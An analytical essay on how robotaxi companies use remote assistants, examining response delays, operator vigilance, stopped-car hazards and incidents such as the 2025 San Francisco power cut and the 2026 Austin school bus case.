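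Waymo told Markey that TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had audited its remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it follows this guidance. Waymo said the auditors examined training, daily operations and whether the agents' work counted as assistance or driving. A company could pass such an audit even if its cars often failed to ask for help when they should.

Others in the field give remote assistance some role in safety. BSI also keeps urgent interventions out of remote assistance, but says that remote assistance supports "trip continuation, safety and comfort". Tesla credits its remote staff with "a critical part in supporting vehicle safety". Koopman called the AVSC document "useful and timely" in an interview with AutoVision News. He writes in the more recent *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that he strongly disagrees with any notion, based on that guidance,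 that assistants have no role in safety.

Koopman argues that remote assistants' answers change what the car does, so a wrong answer can hurt someone. He sees no point in asking a question if the answer would not affect the car's behaviour. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he lists questions that an assistant might have to settle, including whether a shape is a person or an optical effect, and whether a car can move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian. The companies answer that the car checks the advice before acting on it, but this protects people only if the car can recognise the mistake.

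The two sides disagree less than they seem to about undetected hazards. Both hold that the car is responsible for detecting danger on the road, and the companies do not claim that remote staff would catch what it misses. Waymo says its requests "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance". Markey's letter calls remote assistants "a critical backup, keeping the public safe", which could easily lead readers to think that someone is ready to brake remotely. If assistance only keeps cars in service, Waymo's safety case must depend entirely on the car, including its ability to detect when it should stop and request help.

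Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, makes the best case for the arrangement. He argues that a car is well designed if it detects when it needs human judgment and requests it, just as a taxi driver is sensible to radio the dispatcher. Without remote help, cars would either freeze in ambiguous situations or proceed with "unwarranted confidence". Miller is right that requesting help is not a sign of failure, but remote staff only remove the need to freeze. A car that proceeds with unwarranted confidence sends no request, so this problem can occur even in a fleet with an excellent call centre.

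### The pressure to ask less

Companies have a financial reason to want fewer requests. Waymo says software improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile. It expects the decline to continue and says staffing will change accordingly.

A company can reduce requests by making the car more capable. Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share is now about 6% because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. Motional does not disclose the total number of interactions, but its explanation is plausible. A company can also reduce requests by letting the car proceed with less assurance than before, so a drop in requests does not by itself show that the car has become more capable.

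Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. Waymo said it had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" and was "refining them to match our current scale". It said it would also give the cars information about power cuts so that they could drive "more decisively".

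There is a good argument for this change, since cars stopped at junctions can block ambulances, and knowing that the power is out makes a dark signal less ambiguous. But "scale" refers to Waymo's fleet and staff, and operating more cars does not make a junction safer to cross. Koopman instead proposes keeping the cautious rule and arranging for more staff in an emergency, which costs more.

Eliminating needless confirmation requests can also eliminate needed ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents receive 10,000 requests and approve the car's plan 9,990 times. Managers could reasonably conclude that the checks are almost always a waste. If they abolish the checks, agents have 10,000 fewer requests to answer, and the saving appears in the next staffing budget, but the ten refusals are lost too. Most of the ten cars that should have waited will probably cross without hitting anything, so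 their trips will look like normal driving in the company's data.

Training a model on remote assistants' answers can have the same effect. Motional says it can train on plans reviewed by humans, with the aim of needing less help. A model trained on 9,990 approvals and ten refusals can be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting approval, so it may learn to do that unless engineers give the refusals extra weight.

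A company could check for this by still sending its agents a random sample of the questions it has eliminated and counting how often the agents refuse. None of the seven companies mentions such a check in its letter to Markey.

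## How quickly can a remote human understand the scene?

Once a remote human gets involved, the answer still has to reach the car before the situation changes. The time this takes has five parts:

$$T = t_{\text{up}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{grasp}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{down}}$$

The car sends pictures to the control centre, where the human notices the request, works out what is happening, decides on an answer and sends it back. If these steps take a total time $T$, a car moving at speed $v$ travels a distance $vT$ before the answer arrives. A slow answer matters much less if the car has already stopped, though a stopped car has risks of its own.

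The remote human usually starts with no knowledge of the scene. In the process that experts describe in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the operator receives, checks and confirms a notification before connecting to assess the scene.

### Delay on the line

Senator Markey's staff asked the seven companies how long a signal takes to travel between a car and its remote staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published these one-way figures:

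| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

In 250 milliseconds, a car at 25 mph covers 2.8 metres and a truck at 65 mph covers 7.3 metres. May Mobility's worst-case delay would double those distances. Motional's video probably takes longer to arrive than its commands because the car has to compress and upload it, while a command contains very little data.

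Waymo argued that network infrastructure matters more than physical distance, but Senator Markey's office thinks Waymo's own figures undermine this. A rough calculation supports the senator. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the Philippines are about 11,000 km from California, so distance alone accounts for at least 55 of the extra 100 milliseconds of delay. However, a car at 25 mph travels only 1.1 metres in 100 milliseconds.

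The companies may not all have measured the same delay. A full measurement includes delay from the camera, video compression and screen as well as the network. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports 413 milliseconds between a turn of the steering wheel and its visible result in a driving simulator at the Technical University of Munich, even though the whole video chain ran on one computer. This is a round-trip delay, so it is comparable to twice a one-way figure. The paper also cites American measurements of mobile network delay, which averaged 82 milliseconds in one set of urban driving tests and reached 358 milliseconds in another study.

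### Driving with a delay

Markey's office cites a 2019 simulator experiment by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In the experiment, 28 people drove a car remotely with delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. The tasks included parking, a double bend and a course marked out with pylons. According to a summary by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, 150 milliseconds did not significantly impair driving, but 300 milliseconds clearly did, particularly on the pylon course. In simpler or slower tasks, participants often coped with 300 milliseconds.

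Trautmannsheimer and colleagues started from a longer delay, their simulator's 413 milliseconds, and added 0, 100 or 300 milliseconds to it. They also varied the picture quality. Their 25 participants, whose average age was 27.5, each completed five drives past incidents such as a rolling box, passengers stepping off a bus and a faulty level crossing.

Participants reversed their steering more often with 300 milliseconds of added delay than with 100. They also crashed 2.3 times as often, but there were so few crashes that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 7.6 times. It is therefore unclear from this experiment whether the longer delay causes more crashes. With 300 milliseconds of added delay and a medium-quality picture, average speed was equivalent to that in the best condition, to within 2 km/h.

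The paper gives more weight to heart measurements, which it presents as an early sign of overload. But its results table shows both heart rate and the time between beats increasing in the same conditions, which cannot both be right. The table also shows heart rate rising with better picture quality at the shorter delay, while the text reports the opposite. The heart data therefore only weakly support the paper's proposal to adapt the display to the operator's physical state.

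In both experiments, people drove continuously, so the delay affected every steering correction. At 25 mph and a total delay of 500 to 700 milliseconds, a car travels 5.6 to 7.8 metres before its driver sees the effect of a correction. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative in which the human draws a path and the car follows it by itself. This minimises the effect of network delay but can lengthen the whole exchange. Remote assistance leaves even more to the car. According to Markey's office, no research or federal standard has established how much delay would make assistance dangerous.

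### Understanding takes longer

Researchers call a person's grasp of an unfolding scene "situation awareness". *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) uses Endsley's three-level model, in which a person perceives the relevant things, understands what they mean together, and predicts what will happen next. Each level depends on the one below. A remote worker might see a pedestrian at once but need several more seconds to judge whether she will step into the car's lane.

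Lu and colleagues (2017) used videos of a three-lane road to test how quickly people can understand a traffic scene. Participants watched clips of different lengths and then reproduced the layout of the traffic. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to reproduce it well, and at least 20 seconds to judge how fast the other cars were moving relative to their own.

Scholtz and colleagues (2004) timed remote operators of semi-autonomous vehicles in field trials on several kinds of terrain. The operators took about 29 seconds to understand the scene when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed. When the vehicle signaled for help but could not specify the cause, they took 162 seconds on average.

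Neither study closely resembles a session at Waymo. An agent who has to say whether cones close a lane does not need to reproduce the positions of all the traffic, and the operators in 2004 had older displays. Waymo's agents also receive a specific question and can rewind the video, so the company's claim that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average is believable. The difference between 29 and 162 seconds may be more informative than either number, because it suggests how much an operator gains from knowing why the vehicle needs help. When the car has not detected a hazard, it supplies no reason, so a remote supervisor who looks at the screen has to find the problem before starting to understand it.

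Drivers inside a car can respond faster than remote assistants. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers took about 3 seconds on average to take over from an automated car on real roads. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) explains that some researchers measure "takeover time" to the first visible movement towards the controls, while others measure it to the first deliberate steering or braking. Drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they understand why they need to take over. Even a distracted driver has been in the scene all along, whereas a remote assistant may have been viewing a scene in another city a moment earlier.

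### What a screen leaves out

A remote human watching a screen does not feel the car brake, lean and climb as a person inside it does. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, recommend that tests of remote drivers ask specifically about the slope of the road and the speed of the vehicle, because drivers inside a car judge both partly by feel. Sound from the scene may be poor or absent, which makes a siren or a shout easier to miss. A flat picture contains fewer cues to depth than direct sight, and it leaves out anything beyond the cameras' view.

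Mobile networks also limit picture quality. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues report that 4G connections typically provide 3 to 8 megabits per second, so the car has to compress its video heavily. They describe a 2022 experiment in which Hoffmann and colleagues degraded the picture step by step and measured reaction times. At the two strongest levels of compression, participants reacted significantly more slowly and judged the picture unsuitable for remote driving. At a milder level, they noticed the loss of quality but did not react significantly more slowly.

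Much less is known about how accurately people understand a remote scene. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, showed ten people eight videos of motorways, A roads, country roads and residential streets. When each video stopped, the participants described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. The researchers used these descriptions to classify what people notice in a driving video. Because the study had ten participants and open-ended answers, it is more useful for deciding what an accuracy test should ask than for estimating how often remote workers are wrong.

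Yanco and Drury (2004) describe an operator at a 2002 robot rescue competition who turned his robot's camera to look at something and forgot to turn it back. He thought he was looking straight ahead when the camera was pointing 90 degrees to the left, and he drove the robot into the crowd. A robotaxi's fixed cameras prevent that mistake, but the remote worker still has to combine several camera views into one picture of the street.

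Remote workers also have some advantages over a driver, since they can look in several directions at once and see lidar measurements. Waymo's 3D drawing probably helps its agents understand the scene faster, though it omits anything the car has not detected.

### Where the time goes

The table below combines these findings for a car that needs help while moving. The transmission times are Waymo's overseas figure, assumed to be the same in both directions. Ten seconds for understanding is towards the lower end of the range in Lu and colleagues' study. The times for noticing and deciding are guesses.

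| Part of the response | Time | Distance at 25 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures reach the human | 0.25 s | 2.8 m | 7.3 m |
| Human notices the request | 2 s | 22 m | 58 m |
| Human understands the scene | 10 s | 112 m | 291 m |
| Human decides and enters an answer | 3 s | 34 m | 87 m |
| Answer reaches the car | 0.25 s | 2.8 m | 7.3 m |
| **Total** | **15.5 s** | **173 m** | **450 m** |

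Understanding the scene takes about two thirds of the total time, and transmission takes 3%. Moving Waymo's overseas work to the United States would save 0.2 seconds per exchange, in which a car at 25 mph travels 2.2 metres. Halving the time it takes to understand the scene would save 5 seconds, or 56 metres at the same speed.

Different guesses change the percentages but seldom the order. If a practised agent answers a simple question in a total of 3 seconds, the half second of transmission is still only a sixth of that. Transmission matters more for a remote supervisor who has been watching the car and already understands the scene. If the supervisor responds in the 1.6 seconds that Exponent allows a driver for an expected hazard, transmission adds another half second, about a quarter of the total.

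A 15-second response could be fast enough for a flooded road that becomes visible 200 metres ahead, since a car at 25 mph takes 18 seconds to reach it. It would have been far too slow for the four seconds in Tempe or the two and a half in San Francisco.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

A remote assistant who watched continuously would not have to wait for a request and would need much less time to understand the scene. But people are poor at watching for rare events. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* traces the evidence to Mackworth, who had people watch a simulated radar display for occasional signals. Their detection accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes. Researchers have since replicated this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. According to *An examination of sustained attention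 during complex multitasking scenarios*, people also react more slowly the longer they spend on a task.

*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how operators turn from active controllers into passive supervisors of systems that very rarely fail. In that role, they become worse at predicting what the system will do and at processing new information. When it does fail, they may struggle to work out what is wrong and how to respond.

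A robotaxi supervisor would rarely have anything to react to. The earlier example assumed an invented rate of 100 unregistered hazards per million miles. At 25 mph, that is one every 400 hours, so a person watching a single car for 40 hours a week would encounter one every ten weeks. Even the safety driver in Tempe, who was in the car and at personal risk, was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

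A person responsible for more cars encounters hazards more often and has less attention for each car. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. The Chinese company Pony.ai reported one for every 20 in early 2025. Waymo has one for every 43, but these agents only answer requests.

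A supervisor who looked at each car in turn for two seconds would return to each one every 6 seconds with three cars, every 40 seconds with 20 cars, and every 86 seconds with 43 cars. In 86 seconds, a car at 25 mph covers nearly a kilometre. The chance that a look begins during a four-second hazard would be 67%, 10% and 5% respectively. These figures are optimistic, because people in the study by Lu and colleagues needed much more than two seconds to reproduce a traffic layout.

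Research on remote operators handling several cars tends not to address how they find problems that no car has reported. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 participants handled up to four simultaneous requests at road works, using three ways of guiding the cars. This is a useful test of interfaces, but participants were responding to cars that had already asked for help.

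A company could monitor its supervisors' alertness and replace anyone whose attention was fading. Researchers have studied the problem for longer in air traffic control, but *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* finds that systems that respond automatically to a detected lapse are still largely absent there. Designers of such a system would have to know which response helps and when its benefit outweighs the disruption. Shorter shifts at the screen are simpler, but attention can begin to decline within half an hour.

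### What drone crews learned

Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who criticised the companies' secrecy about help requests, is a former Navy fighter pilot who later studied drone operators. She thinks robotaxi companies are repeating the military's early mistakes with drones. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarises the five lessons she set out in IEEE Spectrum.

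Cummings's first lesson is that delay makes remote control difficult. She cites a Waymo operator who told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video, when it had already turned red. She would like Waymo's assistants to be closer than the Philippines. This would help a little, but with a quarter-second delay, an assistant misses the red light only if it changed within that quarter second. A person takes several seconds to read the scene and answer, wherever they sit, which leaves much more time for a light to change.

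Cummings's second lesson concerns controls. Some drone crews accidentally shut down the engine when they meant to launch a missile. She sees a similar danger in the video game controllers that some companies use for automated shuttle buses, because the person holding the controller may be mistaken about the vehicle's mode. She says such confusion contributed to a recent shuttle crash in Orlando.

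The third lesson is that a drone operator's workload can be too low as well as too high. In *Driving drones can be a drag*, Chu (2012) described operators who spent most of a shift watching and waiting while automated systems kept the aircraft running. Cummings warns that robotaxi staff can also become less alert in quiet periods and then be overwhelmed in an emergency, when many cars may request help at once.

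The other lessons are about preparation. The military changed its training once it understood which skills remote crews needed, but no regulations govern the qualifications of remote operators for self-driving cars. Waymo retrains its agents every six months. Military drones that lose contact may fly to a safe area or land by themselves. Cummings takes the San Francisco power cut as a sign that robotaxis are less prepared for emergencies.

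The robotaxi companies mostly do not ask remote staff to steer, so the lesson about delay applies less to them than it did to drone crews. The lesson about boredom would apply fully to remote supervisors, who would often have less time to recover from a lapse with a car in a city than with an aircraft in empty air.

### When is the answer urgent?

The companies reply that remote assistance is not time-critical, because a car that gets no answer in time will bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Zoox adds that its robotaxi would not follow advice based on outdated pictures if the advice conflicted with reality or created a safety risk.

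Many requests can tolerate a delay. A lane closed by cones will still be closed 15 seconds later, and a parked car can wait for someone to check the cabin. But Koopman points out that assistants also help decide whether a traffic light is red. The light can change before the answer arrives, so safety depends on the car checking the light again.

Markey's office points out that the companies, in their reply, assume the car can reach a minimal risk condition without human guidance. That assumption fails for any hazard the car has not detected.

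## Is a stopped car safe while it waits for help?

A car that detects a problem, stops and asks for help may be standing in a dangerous place, even though it has done what its designers intended. Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that the minimal risk condition is only the least risky state the car can reach at that moment, and it may still be unacceptably risky. They also found that regulations and standards mostly cover only what happens until the car stops, with hardly any rules for what happens next.

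Stopping can also create a new undetected hazardous state. For example, the car may be blocking an ambulance while its software classifies the stopped car as safe.

### Where a stop creates a hazard

The main danger to a car stopped in a lane of fast traffic is being hit from behind. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 133 metres to stop from 65 mph, but only 37 metres from 25 mph. At the higher speed, the driver must therefore recognise that the car ahead is stationary from more than three times the distance. Kröger and Brettin consider a stop in a motorway lane usually unsafe and a stop on the hard shoulder usually the least risky option, but they don't quantify either risk.

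At a railway crossing, a few metres can decide whether a stop is safe. The Independent's *Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm* (2026) uses a bystander's video to describe how an empty Waymo car stopped between the barrier and the tracks in Austin, Texas, on 7 March 2026. The barrier came down on the car's roof and a train passed inches away. Waymo said the crossing lights came on as the car approached, and that it then made a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres before the tracks. The car evidently responded to the lights but stopped on the wrong side of the barrier. Two months earlier in Phoenix, according to the AI Incident Database, a passenger fled a Waymo car that had driven onto light-rail tracks. A car that is already on the tracks should move off them before it stops to request help.

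At an intersection, one stopped car can block traffic in several directions. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, a resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars were crowding the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them.

A stopped car can also block emergency responders. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) reports that the car had been attempting a U-turn near the site and was standing sideways across the road. A police officer scanned a QR code on the car to contact Waymo and eventually drove the car into a parking garage. The ambulance took another route, according to The Austin Chronicle. A spokesperson for the ambulance service, quoted in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), said the incident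 had no significant impact on patient care.

The filing *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the city fire department's routine for stopped autonomous cars. Firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Each step takes up the time of firefighters who came to deal with an emergency.

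### Who decides that the car can move again?

European Union rules let a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition once its self-checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO 23793-1, an international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, always requires human involvement. In Switzerland, if the car cannot restart by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it.

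A remote operator has to make this decision mainly from the car's own sensor data. If the car stopped because heavy rain had blurred its cameras, the operator sees the same blurred pictures. Relying on the same sensors matters less when they worked properly and the software misread their data, since a person may recognise a plastic bag that the classifier took for a rock. It matters most when the data omit the hazard. If a pedestrian is lying out of view of every camera, the operator could approve a movement as harmful as the Cruise car's pull-over in October 2023.

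Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why a car might make an emergency stop, from flash ice to passengers interfering with the controls. For five of these reasons, they held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants and drew "scenario trees", which start from an event such as a power failure and branch at yes-or-no questions. The car could stop safely in most cases, but in some it would have kept driving in conditions that traffic rules prohibit or that it wasn't designed for. This led them to ask whether someone outside the car should monitor it continuously. The trees show possible outcomes but provide no evidence of how often they occur.

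The operator may also have to choose between two unacceptable options. Suppose a car with a failing component has stopped in a motorway lane. Leaving it there exposes it to fast traffic. Moving it to the shoulder could be worse if the connection drops halfway, if the fault makes the car swerve into the next lane, or if drivers steering round it do not expect it to move. Kröger and Brettin suggest that the operational design domain should perhaps exclude places where it would be unacceptable for the car to stop. A taxi company that applied this strictly might have to avoid tunnels and bridges without a shoulder.

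*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to remote operation. In its example, a car reaches a construction site that lies outside its domain, and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the car has to rely on its own software in conditions that software was not designed for. It might hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. In an earlier simulation, several of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line after losing the connection could be unsafe on an urban road with another vehicle following.

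They propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated system in the car can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the operator. A company would then no longer have to prove that a mobile network never fails. The proposal is a concept with a worked example, and the researchers include Hans of Vay, a company that sells remote driving. It also doesn't solve the detection problem, because the dedicated system has to perceive its surroundings well enough to choose a safe path. If it misses a construction worker, it may steer towards him during the manoeuvre.

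### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Cars that asked a remote assistant to confirm that they could cross a dark junction waited there for the answer, so the backlog of requests added to the congestion.

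Waymo's account and the city's records give the following sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume |
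| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire in Chinatown, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of obstructive automated vehicles than at any other time that day |

The car at the substation was already in the firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m., though Waymo says, perhaps correctly, that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours.

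The ambulance case shows how remote assistance can miss a hazard that a stopped car creates. Emergency staff first called Waymo's hotline 14 minutes after the ambulance set out, and they called again at 5:55 p.m. to ask when someone would come. During the fire in Chinatown, a dispatcher was still on hold ten minutes after calling about the blocked unit. The city had sent companies two messages telling them to keep their cars away from that fire, but such messages do little about a car already stuck there.

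The hotline was supposed to let people at the scene report what a car had missed, but it failed when they needed it. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The city's emergency call centre could hardly spare the staff, because it was handling about 40% more calls than on an average day.

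SFMTA counted 42 separate reports of problems with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes its staff recorded only some of the incidents because they had more urgent work. It cautions that its records were not designed for this purpose and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

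At a conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative cited trade secrets in refusing to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company disclosed 1,593 "stoppage events", which the regulator defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that the count includes ordinary traffic delays, and that it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help it received. Some cars must have stopped more than once, since there were almost twice as many stops as cars.

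More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest manually. That percentage means there were at most 63 retrievals, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63, so the number is very probably 63. Some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cases of emergency workers moving its cars, but the city documented at least four cases involving automated vehicles.

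Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there need fewer confirmations. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, the company apologised and said it had improved training for its hotline staff and introduced a triage system for urgent problems. It declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

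The alert could have helped, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend rides. But suspending rides did not clear the streets immediately. Reports to the city peaked afterwards, probably in part because cars heading for a parking place or depot still had to cross dark junctions. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. An assistant who handles one car's request at a time may not see which car has to move first.

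### Other mass stoppages

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). TechRadar's *I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me* puts Baidu's fleet in the city at more than 500, so perhaps one car in five stopped.

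When Baidu robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Police reported no injuries, and passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that passengers were stranded for hours and that online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the cars.

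Police were still investigating the cause on 1 April, but the failure seems to have differed from the one in San Francisco, where most cars could drive on once a remote assistant answered them. If a shared fault prevents the cars from moving, more remote assistants would not help, and someone would have to go to each car. Chinese authorities later suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

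Cars can also stop together because the same restriction applies to all of them. In April 2024, seven Waymo cars returning to their San Francisco depot met a road closure. The only way around it was the freeway, where Waymo was not then licensed to drive without a human on board. The cars pulled away from the closure and stopped, blocking the drivers behind them, and a roadside team cleared the way within 30 minutes (The Washington Times, 2024). Each car may well have followed its rules correctly.

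Waymo's changes after the power cut did not prevent another mass stoppage in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. KQED reported that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for a fireworks show and blocked it for hours. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) adds that several cars ran out of battery in the gridlock. Marking a blackout on the map could not have helped, because the problem was crowds and empty batteries. Kröger and Brettin had warned that a roadside with room for one stopped car may not have room for a fleet.

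### When requests arrive faster than answers

If Waymo's 70 or so assistants each took 30 seconds to answer a request (an invented figure), together they could answer 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars each asked for help once every five minutes, they would send 200 requests a minute, and the backlog would initially grow by 60 a minute.

The backlog does not grow forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not send another request. Suppose there are $N$ cars, each drives for an average of $\tau$ minutes before it asks again, and the assistants answer $\mu$ requests a minute. With $Q$ cars waiting, the others send $(N-Q)/\tau$ requests a minute. The backlog stops growing when this equals $\mu$, which gives

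$$Q = N - \mu\tau$$

With 1,000 cars, that is $1{,}000 - 140 \times 5 = 300$ cars standing still at any time. Each waits about 2.1 minutes, just long enough to count as a stoppage event in California. Small changes in the assumptions have large effects:

| Assumption | Cars waiting | Average wait, including the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70 assistants, 30-second answers, a request every 5 minutes | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
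| 85 assistants instead of 70 | 150 | 0.9 minutes |
| 60-second answers instead of 30 | 650 | 9.3 minutes |
| A request every 4 minutes instead of 5 | 440 | 3.1 minutes |
| A request every 10 minutes instead of 5 | About 50 | 0.5 minutes |

The time a remote assistant takes to answer each request matters most here, and it is likely to rise in an emergency, when scenes are harder to understand. Mobile networks may also be overloaded or down. The San Francisco power cut knocked out some cellular service, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), although Waymo mentioned only the volume of requests in its explanation.

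Waymo's own figures suggest that requests took longer than 30 seconds on average to answer that evening, or that far fewer than 70 people were available. Even if all of the roughly 7,000 crossings of dark signals that day had required an answer and happened within a single hour, they would have produced only about 117 requests a minute. The assistants in the example can handle 140 a minute, yet a backlog formed that evening. The assistants also serve other cities and answer other questions, and the cars may have sent many requests that did not lead to a successful crossing. Without figures for requests and answer times, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

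Making cars request help more readily, so that they miss fewer hazards, also increases waiting. While the assistants have time to spare, each extra request adds a short wait. Once they are fully occupied, extra requests mainly leave more cars stopped in the road. In the example, if cars request help every five minutes instead of every ten, the number waiting rises from about 50 to 300.

How cautious a car can safely be therefore depends partly on how many remote assistants its company employs and where the car waits. A car parked at the kerb can wait nine minutes without doing much harm, but a car stopped in a fast lane or in front of a fire engine cannot. When an emergency causes many cars to request help at once, the company has the strongest reason to limit those requests, just when the cars are most likely to encounter something unfamiliar. Waymo's blackout marker can safely reduce requests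 about dark signals if the power cut is the only problem at the junction, but after an earthquake there might also be a fallen cable across the road.

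## What happens when the remote human is wrong, and who answers for it?

A car can detect a problem, stop, ask for help and still do something dangerous because the remote human gives it a wrong answer. This happened in front of a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

### One word in Austin

The best account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which draws on video evidence. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no median, and Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop.

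An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another vehicle passed the bus in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and so did the vehicle behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

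The NTSB released these findings on 3 March 2026 and still marked them as preliminary in September. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the investigation could take 12 to 14 months from January, or until early 2027. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects 12 to 24 months. The case is one of at least two dozen in Austin, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports.

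The car responded correctly at first. It registered a possible hazard, stopped and requested help, as remote assistance requires. The remote human's mistaken answer then removed the hazard from the car's model of the street. The hazard was now undetected, so nothing about it would trigger another request.

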